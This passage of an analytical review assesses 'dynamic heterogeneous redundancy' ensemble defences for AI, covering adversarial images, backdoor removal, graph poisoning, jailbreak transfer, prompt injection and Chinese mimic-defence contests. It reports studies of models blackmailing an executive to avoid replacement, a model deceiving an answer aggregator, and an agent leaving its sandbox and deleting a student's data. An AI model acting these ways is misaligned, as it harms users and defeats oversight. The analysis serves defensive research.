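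Under TOG, the ordinary ensemble failed almost completely, because an image built to fool one member fooled all three. The diverse ensemble lost only about four points. Redundancy without diversity therefore gave very little protection here, as Wu's theory predicts. Diversity lowered the score on clean images by nearly three points. Under DAG, the diverse ensemble also scored lower than either of its two unattacked detectors, so the attacked member reduced the combined score.

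The diverse ensemble also did better when the altered images came from an unrelated model. The team used such an ensemble as a target in a mimic defence contest.

A more realistic test used a printed patch that a person holds up to avoid detection. The researchers designed the patch to fool one detector, but it also fooled a second, and only the third detected the person. The paper presents this as a success for the ensemble, but a two-of-three vote would have missed the person. The system could instead raise an alarm whenever any detector detects a person, but this would cause more false alarms.

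Attacks vary widely in how well they transfer from one model to another, which partly supports DHR. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) measured how much an attacker must distort an image to fool a model half the time. An attacker with full access to the model needed a distortion of 0.19, while one who could only query it needed 9.7. Building the image on another model picked at random gave a worse result than the query attack almost half the time. But an attacker need not pick at random and, as the title suggests, could do better by choosing that model carefully.

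Damaging one model at a time simulates accidents better than attacks. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) uses different models, rather than identical copies, to protect networks on small devices against memory errors. A stray memory error is unlikely to affect every model in the same way, but an attacker who knows about all three models can target them all.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

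In one of the paper's image experiments, each step of the attack targeted three networks together. The researchers had trained the networks with a method called EADSR, which adjusts how much the training data differs between members and rewards them for disagreeing when they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report clear gains over ADP and another diversity method, PDD, against multi-step attacks. Accuracy still fell under attack, and in one setting the method reduced performance by about 4%.

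This is the most relevant of the image results because an attacker can often learn how a defence works. The paper's abstract claims that DHR is more effective than existing defences, but this experiment compares it only with other ensembles. The usual comparison is with adversarial training, in which a single model is trained on altered images.

Earlier tests of combined defences, reported by Warren He and colleagues in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017), give reason for caution. Some of the combinations had parts designed to cover each other's weaknesses, and another joined detectors that different teams had proposed separately. An attacker who took the whole combination into account got past each of them with small changes to the image.

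Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One was ADP, a defence used for comparison in both of the paper's tests on 100 categories. Another arranged its networks' outputs as an error-correcting code, which is similar to what Wu borrows from Shannon. An attacker could change many outputs at once, more than the code could correct.

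These results do not show that every ensemble fails. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble* (2023) describes a method that trains each member on some of the altered images that are hardest for the group, and also works to reduce the members' worst weaknesses. The method improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17%, including against attackers with full access. Shukla (2025) reports that PARL, an ensemble trained for diversity, beat earlier ensembles under strong full-access attacks, but calls its robustness "still quite low". Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) wrote in *CARE* that it was still unresolved whether ensembles are generally more robust than single models, which they blamed on the lack of a common platform for testing them.

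### Backdoors and poisoned data

Using varied models might do more against backdoors, since an attacker who tampers with one model may not have tampered with the others. But the paper's experiments mostly test how to clean a model that already has a backdoor, rather than whether variety helps.

The image experiments used encoders, which learn to summarise pictures without labels. Other developers then build on these networks. A backdoored encoder gives any picture containing the attacker's trigger a summary close to those of the attacker's chosen class. The researchers planted their own triggers for every class, then retrained the network until those triggers stopped working. They hoped the changes to the weights would also disable the attacker's unknown trigger. Repeating this process produced several different models to combine.

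On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the success rate of three backdoor attacks fell to nearly zero, and accuracy on images with the trigger came close to accuracy on clean ones. This is a good result, and the defense does end in an ensemble. But the defenders also used one of the three attacks, BadEncoder, to plant their practice triggers, so that test is weaker evidence of how the defense handles unfamiliar attacks.

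Each of the two text experiments produces a single model. In one, the researchers retrained a backdoored BERT language model on a little clean text and variations of it made by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words. The variations raised accuracy on clean text by about 20% but lowered the attack's success rate by only about 3%, so they mainly repaired the damage from retraining on too few examples.

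The other used ensemble distillation. The researchers cleaned copies of a backdoored model in three ways and trained one "student" model to imitate all three. Across six attacks, three datasets and two sizes of BERT, the attack success rates in the paper's table average about 95% before the defense and 15% after it, though the text gives the second figure as 24%. Average performance on clean text fell from about 89% to 79%, nearly doubling the number of errors, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did not suffer significantly.

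Distillation may be a useful way to remove a backdoor, but it is not redundancy, because once the student model is in use there is nothing to compare its answers with.

The remaining experiment used graphs, which are networks of linked items. The task was to sort scientific papers by subject from their contents and citations, using two standard collections of 2,708 and 3,312 papers. An attacker corrupts the data before training by adding or removing links. The defence, DHRGNN, makes one cleaned version of the graph from its links and another from the papers' contents, and a third component combines them. As the researchers increased the corruption, DHRGNN lost the least accuracy of the five methods compared. It matched an ordinary neural network on uncorrupted data.

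This attack does reach the whole system, because every part learns from the same corrupted graph. But the two attack methods, Metattack and Nettack, alter the graph to fool an ordinary graph network, not this defence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for seven specific graph defences, including three of DHRGNN's rivals. Against these attacks, most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended network. The published test does not show whether DHRGNN would do better.

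### The parts that move

Zhang and colleagues call their validation limited and say that checking diversity is only one step. They leave the adjudicator, model replacement and feedback to later work. Apart from the single-model repairs, they therefore tested only diverse ensembles, which researchers were building before anyone applied DHR to AI. The experiments also omit flaws in the software and hardware beneath the models, which a DHR system is supposed to cover.

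The missing experiment would run a pool of models, let an attacker learn from repeated attempts, and measure whether replacing models makes the attacks fail. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) comes fairly close. It describes a large group of networks with random variation between them, so that an attacker never has perfect knowledge of the target, and reports that this defeats attackers who can alter the input only by a limited amount.

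In the same year, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to attack randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker looks for a change to the input that works on average across many versions, and so doesn't need to guess which one will be running. Rotation would help against this only if the models in the pool had few weaknesses in common, as with the name servers.

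Later work applies DHR to vehicles. *Dynamic heterogeneous redundancy-based endogenous security and safety for connected automated vehicles*, published in September 2025 by a team that includes Purple Mountain Laboratories, reports test results described as preliminary in its subtitle.

### Language models and agents

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the approach can protect large language models. They name two attacks it would have to counter: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. There seems to be little published testing of DHR itself on such models, or on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

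Injection is hard for the design to handle because the input agent copies the request, including any hidden instructions, to every executor. The defence then depends on the models reacting differently, which they sometimes do. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to build strings of odd characters, then tried them on commercial models. By trying several strings on each request, they got harmful answers to about 87% of requests from GPT-3.5, 47% from GPT-4 and 2% from Claude 2. These models are now old, but the differences show that the choice of executors can matter a great deal.

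Models from different companies make the same ordinary mistakes more often than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. A system that checked two such models for disagreement would therefore miss 60% of their joint errors.

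Shared designs and shared developers explained part of the overlap, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. This is a problem for DHR because a buyer will want the best models as executors, and those make the most similar mistakes. Programs written by AI showed a similar overlap in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

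The adjudicator also has a harder job with text than with labels. Three good summaries of a document will use different words, so the adjudicator has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Another language model is the obvious choice for this, but it can be fooled too. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025), by Lorenz Wolf, Sangwoong Yoon and Ilija Bogunovic, studied a system in which several models answer and others merge the answers. The system won 49.2% of comparisons on a standard test of helpfulness. A single model instructed to deceive the rest cut this to 37.9%, which wiped out the benefit of combining them. Under a simple voting system, that model would have had only one vote.

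With agents, the adjudicator must also compare actions before they happen, since three executors can't each send the same payment. After a few steps, the executors may have opened different files and be following different but equally sensible plans. Comparing only important actions, such as payments and deletions, would be more practical, but it would miss harm done through other actions.

### A goal that all the models share

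If every executor has learned the same bias or unwanted goal, comparing their answers can't reveal it. This is a common-mode failure that occurs without an attacker.

There is good evidence that models from different companies can share a bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found that all five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They traced this partly to the human ratings used in training, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. So three assistants trained on such ratings could all approve a user's bad business plan.

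By Condorcet's theorem, majority voting makes matters worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

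If those three models were the executors and chose independently, at least two would choose blackmail in about 94% of runs, compared with an average of 85% for a single model. Exactly two would choose it in about 34% of runs, and a majority rule would then mark the model that refrained as the suspect. The researchers built the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The same calculation applies to any bad choice that most of the executors favour.

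Different origins do help against some of the ways models acquire unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on lists of numbers generated by an owl-loving model also came to prefer owls, even though the lists never mentioned them. This generally happened only if both models had started from the same base model. Executors with different base models would therefore be safer from this kind of hidden transfer, but they would still share whatever the training data openly teaches all of them.

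A designer could also have the system stop and ask a person whenever the executors disagree, instead of following the majority. One executor without the bad goal would then be enough to block a payment or a threatening email. That rule would cause more interruptions, and it fails if every executor has the bad goal. In that case the defender needs a check that does not depend on the models' judgement, such as a fixed spending limit.

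## Contests, deployments and reception in China

Researchers choose the attacks used in laboratory tests, but Wu's colleagues have also invited outsiders to attack working systems. Chinese companies have begun to install some of these systems.

### The "Qiangwang" contest

The "Qiangwang" (强网, roughly "strong network") mimic defence contest has run every year since 2018. Purple Mountain Laboratories hosts its official website and holds the finals alongside its own conference in Nanjing. Hundreds of teams from 12 countries took part in the first five editions and made about ten million attacks on network equipment and industrial controllers, according to *内生安全赋能网络弹性的构想、方法与策略*, an article by Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal.

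The article calls these "white-box injection" attacks, in which attackers may plant a flaw inside the system and so skip the hardest part of an attack, finding one. But if the flaw is in only one of three executors, the other two can outvote it, so planting the same flaw in two would be a harder test.

*Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a review from a university and a research institute in Chengdu, reports that 40 teams attacked mimic devices for industrial networks more than 950,000 times over several days in 2020 without interrupting the service.

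The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one attempt. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 950,000 attempts, p is about 3 in a million. But a scanner can send thousands of nearly identical requests in a minute, and if the first one fails, the rest probably will too. If each team counts as a single attempt, n is 40 and p could be as high as 7%.

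An uninterrupted service is not necessarily a secure one, since attackers could still have stolen data. Without an ordinary device under the same attack for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the resistance came from the architecture.

The contest prizes are small for work of this kind. CTFtime (2025), a site that tracks hacking contests, lists 40 teams in the 2025 finals and prizes totaling 170,000 yuan (about $24,000), of which the winning team, Lilac, received 30,000 yuan. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought and sold software flaws, was offering up to $2.5 million for one way into an Android phone. Strong teams enter for the reputation, but someone with a valuable attack has little reason to reveal it there. The 2025 finals also scored teams on solving separate problems, so the ranking does not show whether anyone broke a mimic system.

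The sixth edition, in 2023, had an AI target. Its organisers had also run the image experiments described above. They combined several road-sign detectors into one system and disclosed only one to the contestants. In the organisers' own tests, images built to attack one detector badly damaged its performance. The same images did much less harm to the other detectors, although they could still lower their scores. The organisers called the system's performance in the contest excellent but did not give a success rate for the attacks.

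The contest therefore tested secrecy as much as diversity. Contestants could see only one detector and had to hope that an image designed to fool it would also fool the hidden ones. A real attacker might steal the hidden detectors, or train copies of them by sending the system many images and recording its answers. In the same year, Wu, Zou and colleagues set a higher standard by describing a system that would stay safe even if the attacker could see all its flaws. Disclosing every detector to the contestants would have tested whether the contest system met that standard.

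The ninth edition took place in December 2026. Nearly 600 teams, 124 of them international, entered the online qualifying round, according to 沈 (2026) in *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会将于12月初举行*. The finals had six tracks, including one on AI, and 沈 reports that all the targets came from real systems such as connected vehicles, satellite links and drones. The organisers also added a test for common-mode vulnerabilities, which can cause failures that voting cannot catch.

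### Routers, phone networks and cars

By early 2025, more than 40 mimic products in over 20 categories had passed tests, according to Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *网络安全战略与方法发展现状、趋势及展望*. The tests included national evaluations and trials on live networks. The products include routers, name servers, web servers and storage systems, and some of the name servers and web servers are in regular use. The count comes from people who developed the technology and does not show how often the products fail under attack.

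The 2026 review reports demonstrations of 5G small cells (low-power base stations) in 28 provinces, and chips in the monitoring systems of electricity substations. Its most detailed figures come from a pilot in a 5G core network, the part of a mobile network that authenticates phones and directs their traffic. China Mobile's system uses micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder cannot easily move between them. The system used less than 3% of the virtual machines' processor time and memory, and the core service was available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The plan was to cover about 200,000 virtual machines across the country by 2025. The review took these figures from earlier publications rather than making its own measurements.

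Those numbers are weak evidence for DHR. The review describes a central controller with plug-ins that handle traffic, but its description includes no parallel executors or voting. Running every network function three times would add about 200% to the computing load, not 3%. Availability measures how often the service is up, not how many attacks fail. The review does report that the system contained attacks inside the network, but micro-segmentation is designed to do that and doesn't depend on Wu's theory.

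The car system is closer to the original design. According to the 2026 review, it suppressed 100% of differential-mode disturbances in white-box tests. Comparison reveals such disturbances by definition, so the result is less impressive than it looks. To save hardware, the system uses two redundant units. A mismatch between them shows that something is wrong, but there is no majority to settle it, so the engineers linked the comparison to the car's existing safety monitoring to decide how the car should respond.

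沈 reported that Wu and SAIC, a large Chinese carmaker, launched a production car with an endogenous security system in December 2026. Purple Mountain Laboratories also signed cooperation agreements with Huawei, ZTE and several smaller companies. If SAIC publishes data from the car, the data could provide evidence that no contest can, such as the number of false alarms over years of ordinary driving.

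### An answer to American and European policy

The two articles in the Academy's journal present the theory as a matter of national strategy. Both respond to cyber resilience, the policy of building systems that keep working during an attack and recover quickly afterwards. The European Union gave this policy legal force in its Cyber Resilience Act, under which manufacturers must meet security requirements to sell digital products there from December 2027.

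Wu, Zou and colleagues regard such rules partly as a trade barrier. They also argue that American export controls on vulnerability information are meant to keep China from learning about flaws and to keep its products out of foreign markets. This helps explain why DHR appeals to them, since it is meant to protect systems without a list of known flaws and would let China build trustworthy systems from foreign components that it cannot fully inspect.

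Wu, Ji and colleagues call endogenous security an original Chinese theory and the first in the world to offer a defence that needs no prior knowledge of flaws or attacks. They object that the American "secure by design" policy still depends on reducing flaws, and that zero trust, which checks every request for access, is expensive and may intrude on privacy.

The claim to originality is only partly right. The same article lists 14 techniques from a framework by MITRE, an American research organisation, including diversity, redundancy and unpredictability. Some American researchers had combined several of these ideas much earlier. In *On-Line Intrusion Detection and Attack Prevention Using Diversity, Generate-and-Test, and Generalization* (2003), James Reynolds and colleagues described a system that ran different server programs side by side and compared their outputs to detect unknown attacks.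 Wu's contribution is better described as a general architecture with a changing pool of executors, a theory to go with it, and a large effort to turn the architecture into products.

Research from abroad also gives the idea some independent support. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* (2011), Miguel Garcia and colleagues examined about 15 years of vulnerability records for 11 operating systems and found that several combinations shared few vulnerabilities. This is more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's result, although it covers only reported flaws.

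In 2023 the authors asked government for a law on cyber resilience, a body to approve digital products before sale, national test centres that would give each product an "endogenous security coefficient", and insurance for products that meet the standard. In 2025 they also asked for fines for manufacturers that fall short, large demonstration projects in industries such as finance and energy, and a Chinese trust mark. Government buyers would favour products with the mark, and products without assured resilience would be kept out of critical infrastructure.

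The request to make manufacturers responsible is easier to defend than the request for a trust mark, because it lets each company choose its own remedy. Products would earn the mark by passing tests such as the white-box test from Wu's own programme, and that test suits systems with several executors. Unless companies that made their products safer through formal proof or a memory-safe language had another way to earn the mark, the rule would favour one architecture over better ones.

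Official support so far has come mainly through research funding and standards. The National Key R&D Program helped fund the 2023 article, and state plans list endogenous security as a research priority. By early 2025, 11 industry standards for mimic equipment were in force. The GSMA, the international association of mobile operators, has published a document based on China Mobile's micro-segmentation, which lends more support to that technique than to voting.

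China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for AI research and risk monitoring but does not require any particular architecture. Trusted computing, a rival Chinese approach that checks software against a known good state, is better established in the rules than endogenous security, since the 2019 national standard for protecting information systems includes it.

### Attackers with AI

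Wu now makes his case mainly through AI. In October 2026 he told a security conference in Beijing that autonomous AI attacks were going beyond what human experts can do, and that passive defence could not keep up (郭, 2026, *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界*). He called for manufacturers to build security into their products from the start and make it the default, so that customers do not have to add it. A month later he said that his theory could also be used to measure the resilience of AI systems, according to 沈.

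Faster attackers weaken the case for patching, but they are a problem for DHR too. The 2026 review assumes that an attacker begins with incomplete knowledge of the executors' flaws and must break into the executors one after another, which takes time. An attacker with enough AI agents could search every program in the pool at once, save the flaws they find, and then use two of those flaws together to make two executors return the same false answer.

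The review also assumes that executors fresh from the pool contain no malicious code planted for the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wu, Zou and colleagues that untrusted "black box" components can form a trustworthy platform. The vote could still work if each supplier had planted a different backdoor and the suppliers did not cooperate, but it would fail if most of the executors contained the same compromised component, such as a shared compression library.

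The paper is sympathetic to Wu, which makes its list of unsolved problems more credible. The list includes the familiar problems of protecting the adjudicator and avoiding false alarms, as well as immature tools for managing different executors. Nobody has yet proved how much security DHR provides against an attacker who has unlimited resources or knows part of the replacement schedule.

### Other meanings of "endogenous"

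Many people who apply the Chinese word 内生 ("generated from within") to AI are not talking about Wu's theory. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, has a category of endogenous risks, called "inherent" in the official English version. It separates these risks, which arise in models, data and AI systems, from risks in how people use AI. A second version in 2025 added a category for wider effects on society.

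The framework's endogenous risks are much like Wu's endogenous problems, and include opaque models, poisoned data, and flaws in software and supply chains. But it recommends different remedies, such as more explainable models, secure development and careful handling of training data, which don't depend on running several models and comparing them.

Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory makes a similar distinction for AI agents. 李 (2026) reports in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* that Hu counts hallucination and opacity as endogenous risks, and the use of agents for attacks as a derived risk. Hu also spoke at the December conference where Wu presented his new book, but that does not mean he agrees with Wu's remedy.

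Wu Shizhong, who wants models calibrated and aligned, also differs from Wu Jiangxing in relying on threat recognition. According to 胡, Wu Shizhong said in September 2026 that AI should spot the faint signs of an attack and predict it before it forms. DHR is supposed to make recognising threats unnecessary.

Others use "endogenous" for something good inside a model. 招 and colleagues reported that Zeng Yi of Renmin University wants AI to develop "endogenous moral judgement" through self-perception and empathy. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said in November 2026 that open models have no outer safety net and must rely on their endogenous abilities, according to 赵 (2026) in *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*. He meant safety that a model keeps after anyone can download it, and he warned that other developers may get around it.

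The security company Qi An Xin has used Wu's phrase, 内生安全, for its own approach since 2019. Its version combines a customer's computer systems and security tools, their data, and the staff who run them, so that security grows with the business. This requires only one copy of each program, so counting Chinese documents that mention 内生安全 would greatly overstate support for DHR.

### Limits on what AI may do

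The Chinese taxonomy paper on decidability includes remedies such as graded permissions and rollback. For example, an agent that wants to delete a database would need a person's permission, and the operator would keep a copy to restore. A DHR system would instead ask several agents and compare their answers in a vote.

李 reported that much of the discussion of agents at the 2026 China National Computer Congress also concerned identity and permissions. One speaker proposed that an AI should never set its own final goals, approve its own evolution, or extend its own resources or permissions. Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a case in which a student told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's work computer and deleted all the data.

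A vote among three agents might have prevented this, if the other two had stayed in the sandbox. Denying the agent any access to the work computer would have been more reliable, and a backup would have limited the loss. Wu could fairly reply that such barriers are also software and have flaws, as the escape of OpenAI's models showed. But that also supports putting two different barriers one behind the other, which uses Wu's principle of diversity without a vote.
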